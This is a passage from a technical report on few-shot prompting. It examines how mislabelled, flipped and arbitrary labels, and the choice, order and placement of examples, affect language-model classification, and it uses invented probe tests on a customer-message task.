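| Model recognises the task | A wrong label confuses the model; smaller models tend to copy it and larger ones tend to rely on what they know | Wrong labels make little difference |
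| Model doesn't recognise the task | The model mostly copies the label, right or wrong, and larger models do so more often | The examples don't work, and the model tends to repeat the first label |

In one test, the model had to name the colour of an object. The prompt paired "lime" with the false label "gold" and then gave "lime" again as the query. The false label weakened the signs that the model had recognised a task about colours. It also received more attention than any other label, because its input matched the query exactly.

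Larger models can therefore be more or less vulnerable to a wrong label, depending on whether they already know the task. Knowing it makes them better at ignoring the label. When the task is unfamiliar, they are better at finding the example that resembles the query, and so more likely to copy its label. This is the risk for a writer who has an unusual rule and uses a system that retrieves similar examples. If 5% of the labels in the pool are wrong, the closest example has a wrong label for about one query in twenty, and a large model may well copy it.

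The experiment used exact copies of the query, which makes the effect look stronger than it would be with similar messages. Even an exact copy doesn't always determine the answer. Kossen and colleagues added the query to ten film reviews, with its label under the scheme in use. When the labels were reversed or arbitrary, one copy improved accuracy, but it took four copies to make accuracy perfect.

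### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels give the model a consistent alternative to the usual rule. They swap the classes throughout, for example by calling every positive review "negative", so a model that follows the demonstrations should swap its answers too.

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested flipped labels on the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM families. Small models ignored the flipped labels and answered according to the words' usual meanings. Large models could follow the demonstrations instead, even though they may have stronger expectations about the words. The researchers also tested arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the models couldn't rely on the labels' meanings. The ability to learn these mappings also came mainly with size. Instruction tuning improved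 this ability, but it increased the models' reliance on the words' usual meanings even more.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp contrast between small and large models. They found that small models do change their predictions when the labels are flipped, and that flipped labels never completely override what large models learned in training. But their own accuracy figures show much of the same contrast. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the labels were flipped, counting an answer as correct if it followed the labels in the prompt.

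| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34 | −3 | 26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Falcon 7B | 49 | 39 | 20 |
| Falcon 7B, instruction-tuned | 63 | 46 | 42 |
| Falcon 40B | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 29 | 30 | 53 |

Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model, followed flipped labels almost as accurately as normal ones, and tuning made both Falcon models worse at following flipped labels on all three tasks. The disagreement is mainly about confidence. Llama 2 70B remained less certain of its answers with flipped labels, and the gap levelled off instead of closing as the number of examples grew. On news topics, where the experiment shifted four labels by one place, the model was 51 points less accurate than with normal labels, despite its size.

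Telling the model in one prompt that the labels were swapped, so that negative meant positive and vice versa, improved accuracy when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many. Neither a long list of examples nor a warning reliably gets a model to follow a rule that contradicts its own label words, at least with models of that generation.

Models learned arbitrary labels more easily than flipped ones but less easily than normal ones. They learned at about the same speed whether A meant negative and B positive or the reverse, so they don't seem to associate either letter with a particular class beforehand.

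The order of conflicting labels also matters. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, with the normal ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The models leaned towards whichever labelling came last, though an ideal learner would treat all three orders alike. So if a firm changes its definition of class A and adds new examples after the old ones, the new definition has some advantage, but deleting or relabelling the old examples is safer.

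### How a small model looks up a label

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how arbitrary labels work inside three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). The prompts contained up to 12 short sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar". The models process a prompt in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another.

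The lookup has four main steps:

1. In the middle layers, about 20 heads copy the class of each sentence to the position of the label that follows it. That position then holds both the label and the class of its sentence.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the query.
3. In the upper layers, about 90 "reader" heads compare this class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
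4. Later parts of the network turn the result into a probability for each label.

To check that the two pieces of information are separate, Gao and Gao inserted internal values from one prompt into another that differed in only one way. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, the change in the answer travelled through the part of the attention mechanism that determines what a head copies. When they replaced a sentence with one from the other class, the change travelled through the part that determines where a head looks. Replacing a sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect.

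Replacing a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, while keeping the label, mislabels that example. In Qwen3-4B, with six demonstrations, this shifted the answer by 2.87 nats (units of log-probability), which changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18. In the other two models the shift was only 0.2 to 0.3 nats, a factor of at most 1.4. Models of similar size can evidently differ a great deal in how much one wrong label affects them.

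The way attention heads read labels also explains why more examples offer some protection against wrong ones. A head's total attention to the matching labels stays roughly constant, so each label gets a smaller share as more are added. If the shares are equal, one wrong label among two matching examples cancels the right one, while one among six leaves the right label with five times as much attention as the wrong one.

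The lookup works fully only if at least one label appears at least twice in the prompt. Other labels can occur just once. Qwen3-4B found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

In the early layers, 16 heads detect repeated labels, and their signal reaches the end of the prompt. Without this signal, the reader heads attend mostly to the first position in the text, where there is no label to copy. One reader head put 91% of its attention there when all four labels were different, and 21% when two labels each appeared twice. Adding the signal artificially shifted the reader heads' attention back to the labels. The 16 heads account for only about half of the signal in Qwen3-4B, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. The dependence on repetition is also much weaker in Llama, which still produced a label for 67%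 of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Such a gate makes sense for a model that mostly reads text without demonstrations, where copying a label would usually be a mistake. Gao and Gao tested this explanation by training tiny transformers from scratch. No gate developed when labels were always reliable. When the correct label could be predicted only if labels repeated, four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

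The prompt at the start of the report has one A and one B, so no label repeats. On a small base model like Qwen3-4B, it might fail for this reason alone, even if its two examples had ruled out every rival rule. Adding a second example of either class would remove this cause of failure.

The heads that read labels favour those near the end of the prompt. About two dozen other heads in Qwen3-4B offset this by lowering the probability of the label that came last. When Gao and Gao disabled these other heads, the average margin in favour of the correct label nearly tripled, but the model then favoured whichever label had appeared most recently. With the heads working, shuffling 12 demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but it still moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the individual prompts.

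These heads don't necessarily cancel the effect that Kossen and colleagues found, because that effect concerned which of two labelling schemes came last, and both schemes used the same labels.

### Word meanings and model size

With real words as labels, the model has a second source of answers. Gao and Gao separated the two by writing each prompt once with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the same words exchanged. Write $R$ for the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ for the part that follows the words' meanings. The two parts add up when the labels are natural and oppose each other when they are flipped:

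$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ is about 2.87 and $P$ about 2.52. The demonstrations and the word meanings have almost equal effects, which nearly cancel when the labels are flipped. The researchers repeated the measurement on four sizes of Qwen3, a model family Alibaba released in 2025, extending the flipped-label experiment to much newer models than those of 2023.

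| Margin in nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels (foo, bar) | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Natural word labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Flipped word labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations, R | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows the word meanings, P | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding about model size, though the change is gradual. The smallest model favors neither the flipped labels nor the usual meanings, while the largest favors the flipped labels by a factor of nearly three. Both parts grow with size, but the one that follows the demonstrations grows faster. The readers, the gate and the heads that hold back the last label exist at every size, but their strength changes, as does the strength of other heads that hold back the label suggested by a word's meaning.

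In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning made both parts about two and a half times as large, raising the demonstrations' part to 7.30 nats and the meanings' part to 6.75, but the balance between them hardly changed. The Qwen3-4B results therefore only weakly support the earlier finding that tuning favours word meanings, while the Falcon results clearly support it.

The word meanings mostly affect the answer through a route outside the lookup circuit, which Gao and Gao have not traced in as much detail. Their account is also limited to short sentences, one-token labels, mostly two classes, and models with at most 8 billion weights. It doesn't cover instructions or long answers. A formula for the readers' attention worked with 12 demonstrations but failed with 18. None of these experiments show what happens when a model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model might discount a label that contradicts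 the others, or it might produce a complicated rule that fits them all.

Gao and Gao found that some classes never worked as a basis for the lookup, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. These included classes defined by a word's third letter or by whether a number was odd or even. The researchers could find no simple internal signal for any of the classes that failed, and when they inserted one by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The evidence is a correlation from a few small models, but it suggests that correct labels can't teach a model a distinction it doesn't already represent in some form. For such a distinction, describing the rule or using a model that can reason step by step is a better choice than adding examples.

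### Which labels to check

Labels need the most care on examples where the target rule and its rivals give different answers. In the earlier calculation with the deadline and angry-tone rules, one calm message with a deadline raised the probability of the right answer from 0.23 to 0.79. If the writer gives that message the wrong label, B, the probability falls to 0.06. Wrongly labelling an angry message with a deadline as B leaves the probability at 0.23, because both rules assign that message A and the error counts equally against them.

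That second mistake is harmless only as long as no third rule explains it. A few more mistakes like it would support "A if the tone is not angry", for instance. A mistake also matters more in a short prompt, where the writer may have included only one example to exclude a particular rival rule. Having two people label each of these deciding examples separately can help, as can adding a second example that excludes the same rival if one is easy to write.

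If a system retrieves examples for each query, every label in the pool needs checking, because any example may be the closest match to some query. Checking matters least for a large fixed set of examples on a familiar task. There, a sample of 100 labels gives a rough estimate of the error rate, and a few percent of wrong labels will probably not change many answers. Even on a familiar task, there is no reason to use random labels on purpose, because an instruction can name the permitted labels and the format without putting false examples in the prompt.

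Some kinds of mistake are also tolerable in written reasoning. Min and colleagues cite work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who found that errors such as wrong equations did less harm than expected, while reasoning taken from a different problem did serious harm. A wrong answer is still not worth risking in an example meant to show a convention, such as how to round a figure.

### When to use arbitrary labels

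Label words help when their ordinary meaning matches the rule. If the firm calls its classes "names a deadline" and "no deadline", the words and the examples support each other. If it calls them "urgent" and "can wait", the model may label an angry complaint "urgent" even though it names no deadline, unless the examples outweigh the word's ordinary meaning. Flipped labels are the extreme case of this mismatch. When a fixed coding scheme requires misleading names, the prompt can use A and B instead, and code can convert the answers to the required names afterwards.

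Arbitrary labels make the model rely on the examples, which is useful when the label words would otherwise suggest the wrong rule. They also make weak examples easier to notice. A prompt with the labels "positive" and "negative" may reach high accuracy even if its examples contribute almost nothing, but if the labels are A and B, the model can learn the mapping only from the examples. Swapping "positive" and "negative" can also test whether the model is using the examples.

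Arbitrary labels give a weaker signal than natural ones. In Qwen3-8B, the margin was 2.43 nats with arbitrary labels and 6.74 with natural ones, and smaller models may not learn an arbitrary mapping at all. Arbitrary labels also don't exclude other rules that fit the same demonstrations. A writer who uses them should include each label at least twice and check every one.

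## How much the choice and order of examples change the result

A model can perform very differently on two prompts that contain the same correctly labelled examples in different orders. The Bayesian formula ignores order, so it predicts no difference. Researchers first measured the effect carefully in 2021, on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found larger differences than most later work has.

### Frequent and recent labels

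Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and had it judge the sentiment of others. They tried ten sets of four reviews, each in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could take accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two examples, the model got 88.5% right when a particular negative review came before a positive one, and 51.3% when the two were swapped.

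GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels near its end, and labels that are common words in ordinary text. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative, so a label near the end could outweigh a more frequent one. Gao and Gao found that in small recent models, other attention heads largely offset the ones that favour labels near the end.

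These habits mostly push every answer towards the same label, which makes them fairly easy to correct. Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and recorded the probability of each label. They then divided the label probabilities for real queries by these values:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y \frac{P(y\mid D,x)}{P(y\mid D,\text{"N/A"})}$$

With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, although "N/A" expresses no sentiment. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" corrects for this bias. Suppose GPT-3 rates a real review as 58% positive with the same prompt. The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative.

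This method, called contextual calibration, raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples, and cut the standard deviation across example sets from 10.9 points to 1.3. It added less than a point on film reviews, where the same model already scored 93.6%.

Calibration can't correct a model that follows the wrong rule. A model that sorts the firm's messages by tone may give each label equal probability when the input is "N/A" and still put the polite request for a form in B. The method also needs the probability of each label, which a writer may not have, especially if the model reasons before it answers.

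### Ranking orders without labelled data

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found the same swings in models from 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Calibration raised accuracy but left much of the variation. Good orders didn't carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on one with 0.8 billion. Across all 24 orders, the scores of the two GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05.

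Most of the bad orders made a model give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to rank orders without any labelled test data:

1. Put the four examples in each of the 24 orders and let the model continue the text, so that it writes new inputs of the same kind. Discard the labels it adds.
2. Run every order on all of these inputs and record the share $p_v$ that gets each label $v$.
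3. Compute the entropy $-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, which is highest when the labels are equally common, and keep the four orders with the highest values.

Lu and colleagues' GlobalE measure gives an order a score of 0.33 if it leads the model to label 90% of the inputs A, and 0.69 if the model splits them evenly between A and B. Their second measure, LocalE, averages the model's uncertainty about each input, because a model that is very sure about every input is probably not telling the classes apart.

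GlobalE raised accuracy across 11 classification tasks by a relative 13%. On film reviews, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 rose from 66.8% to 81.8%. The largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9% on that task, where its scores already varied by only 0.6 points. It gained 5 points on telling subjective from objective sentences.

An even split is a poor target if the real classes are uneven. If only one message in twenty names a deadline, an example order that leads the model to put half the inbox in A makes it wrong about most of the messages it puts there. An even split also doesn't show which rule the model is following, because it could be sorting by anger if about half the messages are angry.

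### Order sensitivity and selection sensitivity

These experiments don't show whether the order of the examples matters as much as which examples are in the prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the two directly. For each task they drew 10 sets of examples and put each set in 10 orders, which gives a table of 100 accuracies. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the sets in one order, averaged over the orders. With $a_{ij}$ for the accuracy of set $i$ in order $j$, $M$ sets and $P$ orders,

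$$S_{\text{order}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\operatorname{sd}(a_{i1},\dots,a_{iP}),\qquad S_{\text{selection}}=\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}\operatorname{sd}(a_{1j},\dots,a_{Mj})$$

Here is an invented table for the message task, with three sets and three orders:

| Accuracy (%) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 80 | 84 | 88 | 4 |
| Set 2 | 86 | 88 | 84 | 2 |
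| Set 3 | 83 | 80 | 86 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 4 | 2 | |

The order sensitivity is (4 + 2 + 3)/3 = 3 points, and the selection sensitivity is (3 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3 points. Yet the sets' averages hardly differ, at 84%, 86% and 83%. Much of the variation comes from particular combinations of set and order. Order 2, for instance, is the best for set 2 and the worst for set 3. Both measures include this variation, so they can be nearly equal even when neither the sets nor the orders differ much in overall quality.

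"The same order" also needs a definition when the examples differ. For classification, Li and colleagues grouped the examples in each set by label, then rearranged every set in the same way. Reordering the examples therefore changed the sequence of labels, but replacing them did not.

Researchers tested GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on 500 inputs per task. The tasks included sorting news and encyclopedia entries, multiple-choice questions, and mathematics. Classification prompts had two examples per class, or 8 to 28 in total, and mathematics prompts had eight. The average standard deviation in performance was 1.97 percentage points when the order of the examples changed and 2.25 when the selection changed.

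| Model | Order sensitivity (points) | Selection sensitivity (points) | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.85 |

Changing the examples or their order usually affected larger models less. The choice of examples affected results about 9% more than their order did in classification, and 46% more in mathematics. Some averages depend heavily on a few tasks. For example, Llama 3 8B had an order sensitivity of 8.8 points when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, but 1.0 when sorting news into four.

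Part of the 1.97 points is sampling noise. If the model is right under one order and wrong under the other on 10% of queries, a 500-query test will show a standard deviation of about 1 point even when the orders are equally good. Typical order effects on these models are therefore small, and much smaller than the 39-point swing on GPT-3. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) likewise treats order as a minor factor in its classification and regression experiments, reporting a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the average loss.

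Li and colleagues tested no full-size frontier model and acknowledge that they left out GPT-5 and Claude. The small average effects for short labelled examples may also not hold for long worked solutions, where Chung and colleagues found that order matters more as the number of examples grows.

### Searching with labelled inputs

A writer with a development set can try several orders. Li and colleagues sampled up to 128 random orders, picked the one with the highest accuracy on up to 1,000 labelled inputs, and tested it on new ones. They compared its accuracy with that of the best order, which they identified using the test answers. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. Mathematics and other tasks with written answers needed 64 to 100 orders to reach over 95%. Choosing an order with about 250 labelled inputs worked nearly as well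 as using 1,000.

The 98% is weak evidence for searching, because an average order already comes close to the best. On sorting *New York Times* articles by topic, 12 models averaged 51.1% over random orders, 55.8% with the chosen order and 56.9% with the best. The average order therefore reached 90% of the best accuracy without any search. Searching could still prevent very low accuracy. On the encyclopedia entries, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% but reached 63.7% with the chosen order.

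Good orders didn't transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). Nine models averaged 14.8% on MATH with random orders, 18.8% with the best order for MATH, and 14.5% with the best order for GSM8K. This isn't surprising, because the experiment defined an order by the alphabetical rank of the examples, and there is no reason that the alphabetically third problems in GSM8K and MATH should go in the same position.

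*PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) tests more elaborate searches. Its method gives each example a score and samples orders at random; the higher an example's score, the more likely it is to come early. It tests these orders on labelled inputs, adjusts the scores to favour orders like the best fifth, and repeats. The table shows average accuracy over five classification tasks.

| How they chose the order | Qwen2.5 7B, 8 examples | Qwen2.5 7B, 32 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples |
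|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as drawn | 72.6% | 74.3% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| GlobalE | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| LocalE | 73.8% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Best of several random orders | 74.8% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 78.0% |
| PLR, strongest version | 76.1% | 76.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The two entropy methods gained little over leaving the order alone. The comparison may be unfair, because Batorski and Swoboda describe both methods as favouring orders that make the model confident, whereas Lu and colleagues kept the orders with the highest entropy. Trying random orders on labelled inputs gained about two points and needs no special software. The gains also depended on the task. With eight examples, PLR raised Qwen's accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective from 71.5% to 80.9%, but its accuracy on film reviews rose only from 91.1% to 91.4%.

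*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that entropy methods also can't help with open-ended writing, because they need a fixed list of labels. A search that scores finished answers can help with such tasks. PLR raised Qwen's four-shot score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 40.9%.

### Where the block of examples goes

A prompt writer can also move the whole block of examples within the prompt. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by the user's message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed the same five examples at the start or end of the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, or at its end, after the query. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

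On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three positions before the query. Putting the examples after the query lowered accuracy by 18 to 21 points, averaged over the models. The effect was much larger for some models and tasks. The next table shows the share of answers that improved with the examples in each position.

| Model and task | Start of system prompt | After the query |
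|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, one-sentence news summaries | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 3B, longer news summaries | 49% | 1% |
| Llama 3 3B, school mathematics | 42% | 11% |
| Llama 3 3B, questions about a passage | 41% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics | 21.5% | 88% |

The last row shows that no position is best for every model. Over all eight tasks, the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, did best with the examples in the system prompt, while Llama 3 70B usually did best with them at the start of the user's message. Moving the examples also changed fewer of the larger models' answers. On an entailment task, moving them from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of Llama 3 3B's answers and under 10% of Llama 3 70B's.

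The paper reports the largest effect on accuracy as 20 points in one place and 50 in another, so the averages on MMLU are safer to rely on. A writer should put the examples before the query and, if the difference might matter, compare placing them in the system prompt with placing them in the user's message.

### Training models to ignore order

A developer who can change the model's weights can make it less sensitive to order. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how poorly Llama 3 8B does with the worst order of examples on two tasks with written answers. As the number of examples rose from two to six, the average score generally improved, but the score with the worst order could fall. Some of that drop is expected, because six examples have 720 possible orders and two examples have only two, and the lowest of 720 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of two.

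Picking the worst order separately for each query cut the score by at least half on over 50% of queries in one task and over 80% in the other. A writer who uses one fixed order won't get the worst order for every query. The figures matter more if someone else controls the order and wants the model to fail.

To make a language model less sensitive to the order of its examples, Chen and colleagues added a small second network that generates a difficult order for each training prompt. They alternated between training the language model to answer correctly despite that order and training the second network to find a harder one. The language model improved on new tasks, both on average and in the worst case.

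Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, went further and removed most of the information about the examples' order. Normally, each example in a prompt has its own position numbers and can attend to the examples before it. In their version, all the examples start from the same position number and none can attend to another, but the query can still attend to all of them.

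They tested this on three models that read both text and images and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The tests included reordering image-and-text demonstrations, answer options and images. In all 24 combinations of model and test, the model more often gave the same answer in every order, but average accuracy fell in 18 of them. Some answers still changed because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly alter the result. On one small test, more precise arithmetic eliminated these changes.

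Cheng and colleagues recovered accuracy by training the attention part of each altered model to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities. The trained models did about as well as or better than a majority vote over many orders, and needed only one run per query. Blocking attention between examples might still make a task harder to specify, because the model can then compare the two messages of a contrasting pair only indirectly, through the query.

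### Choosing an order in practice

Most prompt writers can't retrain the model, but they can start with equal numbers of examples for each label and alternate the labels, so that no label is in the majority and the prompt doesn't end with a run of one label. This is only a sensible default, because Lu and colleagues found no sequence of labels that worked best across models. If the real classes are very uneven, the writer should also check that the model doesn't put far too many inputs in the rare class.

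A writer can check whether order deserves more attention by running a hundred real messages through the prompt with the examples in two or three orders and counting how many answers change. This requires no labels. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, found that reordering film-review examples changed only 6 to 8% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and that combining the answers from different orders changed accuracy by less than half a point.

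If many answers change, the affected messages are worth reading. The model is probably close to undecided on them, perhaps because it still gives some weight to a rival rule. Adding an example that contradicts that rule could help more than finding a better order, and the improvement is more likely to carry over to a different model.

If order still matters after that, the writer can test 16 random orders on 250 labelled inputs, which takes 4,000 runs. The best order's score on those inputs will be somewhat too high, because it is partly due to luck, and the writer has to repeat the search after switching models.

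For high-stakes decisions, the writer can run each query with the examples in several orders and take a majority vote. If a message gets the wrong label in 20% of orders, a vote over five random orders is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Running the same prompt five times is no substitute, because it gives no information about the other orders. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this in general and show the effect on a related problem, counting the connections in a network. A vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time when all the answers came from the same prompt, and 92% when each came from a different rewriting that renumbered the network's points and reordered its connections.

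Using a few orders removes much of the variation. In their measurements, the error from using a sample of rewritings fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a sample of 16 has about a quarter of the variation of a single rewriting. The firm's staff can handle messages on which the vote is close.

Voting makes a wrong answer more likely when most orders already give one. If a message gets the wrong label in 60% of orders, a vote over five orders is wrong 68% of the time. If the model sorts by tone in every order, voting won't change that, and the agreement between orders will make the mistake harder to notice.

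## Testing that the chosen set fixes the behaviour

A model that sorts messages by tone instead of by deadline can still score well if the customers who set deadlines are usually the angry ones. To find out which rule the model follows, the writer needs probes, which are test messages for which the rules give different answers.

Suppose the firm chooses four demonstrations from earlier in the report and gives no instruction. "This is outrageous, refund my 40 euros by Friday!" and "This is a disgrace. I want the missing part here by Friday!" go in A. The thank-you note about the lamp and "You've overcharged me again. Shameful!" go in B. Two of the twelve rules fit all four demonstrations: the deadline rule, and "deadline and anger", which fits because both A messages are angry.

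All test results for the message task below are invented. The firm labels 250 ordinary messages as a development set, and the model gets 225 right, or 90%. Only 10 of the 250 are calm messages with a deadline, and the model gets 5 of those wrong. Overall accuracy would have dropped only to 88% if it had got all 10 wrong, so it is a poor measure of this problem.

### Probes for each rival

The firm uses 40 probes of each of five kinds, which between them cover every rival on the list.

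| Kind of message | Correct class | Rivals that disagree | Right answers (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, deadline, no money | A | anger; money; anger or money; all four rules that require a combination | 20 of 40 |
| Calm, deadline, money | A | anger; deadline and anger; anger and money; all three | 20 of 40 |
| Angry, deadline, no money | A | money; deadline and money; anger and money; all three | 38 of 40 |
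| Angry, no deadline, no money | B | always A; anger; deadline or anger; anger or money; any of the three | 38 of 40 |
| Calm, no deadline, money | B | always A; money; deadline or money; anger or money; any of the three | 38 of 40 |

The model fails only on calm messages with a deadline. Four rival rules would get these messages wrong, with or without money. But "anger" would also fail on angry messages without a deadline, and "anger and money" and "all three" would fail on angry messages with a deadline but no money. Only "deadline and anger" matches the model's failures.

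Splitting the calm messages by whether they mention money lets the firm check whether the model is following the money rule. A model that followed it would also average 50%, but it would get every calm message with a deadline and money right and every one with a deadline but no money wrong. Here the model gets 50% of each kind right, so it is probably giving the target and the rival about equal weight.

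Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 with similar probes, balanced so that each rule gave each label half the time. Otherwise, a model that always gave the same label could have seemed to follow one of the rules. The firm can't balance its probes for "deadline and anger", because that rule's only errors are putting A messages in B. It needs the B messages in the table to check that the model doesn't just favour one label.

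Forty probes give only a rough estimate. A score of 20 out of 40 has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and even 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%.

To remove the rival rule, the firm adds the demonstration "Could I have the key by Monday, please?" with the label A. If the two rules had equal weight and the error rate is 5%, the Bayesian formula predicts that the probability of A on calm messages with a deadline will rise from 0.5 to about 0.9. The model gets 73 of 80 new probes right. On the 250 ordinary messages, the score rises only from 225 to 229.

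The new example shouldn't come from the probes, since the model could then copy its label when tested. If several such examples don't help, the model is probably strongly biased toward the rival rule, and stating the intended rule in an instruction may work better. Asking the model which rule it uses can't replace the probes, because a model's stated rule often doesn't match its answers.

### Swapping the labels

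The next test is to swap A and B in every demonstration and run the ordinary messages again. A model that learns the mapping from the demonstrations should change nearly all its answers. If few answers change, the model is getting them from something else, such as the usual meaning of the label words. A model that guesses between the two labels will change about half its answers.

Before the swap, the writer should run the original prompt twice to see how many answers change without it. Any instruction that defines A and B needs the same swap, or it will contradict the examples.

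In the firm's test, 235 of the 250 answers change, so the model relies on the examples. But the original four demonstrations would probably have passed this test too, since a model that follows "deadline and anger" can swap its answers just as well. The result is also harder to interpret when the labels are meaningful words, because even large models don't reliably follow labels whose meanings have been swapped.

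*From Copying to Composition* (2026) suggests that success on such a test doesn't carry over well to tasks beyond labelling. The researchers trained a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question that depends on the definition. On classification tasks with made-up or swapped class names, the model became better at following the labels assigned in the prompt. But its scores fell by a few points on relational reasoning tasks that also take definitions from the prompt.

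### Removing one example at a time

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define an example's utility as the rise in error when it is removed. For a set $D$ and its example $i$,

$$U_i=\text{error}(D\setminus i)-\text{error}(D)$$

The example helps if the value is positive and hurts if it is negative. If the writer has access to the model's probabilities, *AttriBoT* (2024) gives a more sensitive measure, the change in the log-probability of the model's response. Both measures require $n+1$ runs per test message for a prompt with $n$ examples.

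The firm measures this for its repaired prompt and scores the probes separately. The second column shows which of the twelve rules would fit again if the example were removed.

| Removed example | Rivals that fit again | Ordinary messages | Calm, with a deadline | Angry, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Request for a key | Deadline and anger | 90% | 50% | 95% |
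| Complaint about overcharging | Deadline or anger; deadline or money; any of the three | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| Any one of the other three | None | 91–92% | 90–92% | 93–95% |

On ordinary messages, the request for a key seems to add only 2 points, so a writer who wanted a shorter prompt might delete it, but the probes show that it is essential. Removing one example at a time can also mislead the writer. If the prompt had two calm messages with a deadline, removing either would change little, because the other excludes the same rival. The writer needs to test such examples by removing them together.

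An example whose removal improves the results may be mislabelled, but correctly labelled examples can also do harm. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 film reviews as examples and edited some or all of them so that a negation reversed the sentiment. For instance, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from positive to negative. With all 32 reviews edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96% to 57% for Llama 2 7B and from 98% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

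Replacing the reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", did much less harm, so the content of the edited reviews mattered, not just the space they took up. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models treated the reversal as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary reviews. If so, this is another surviving rival, roughly "give the opposite of what the sentiment word suggests". Using only difficult borderline cases carries the same risk, so the demonstrations should include some ordinary messages.

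### Reordering the examples

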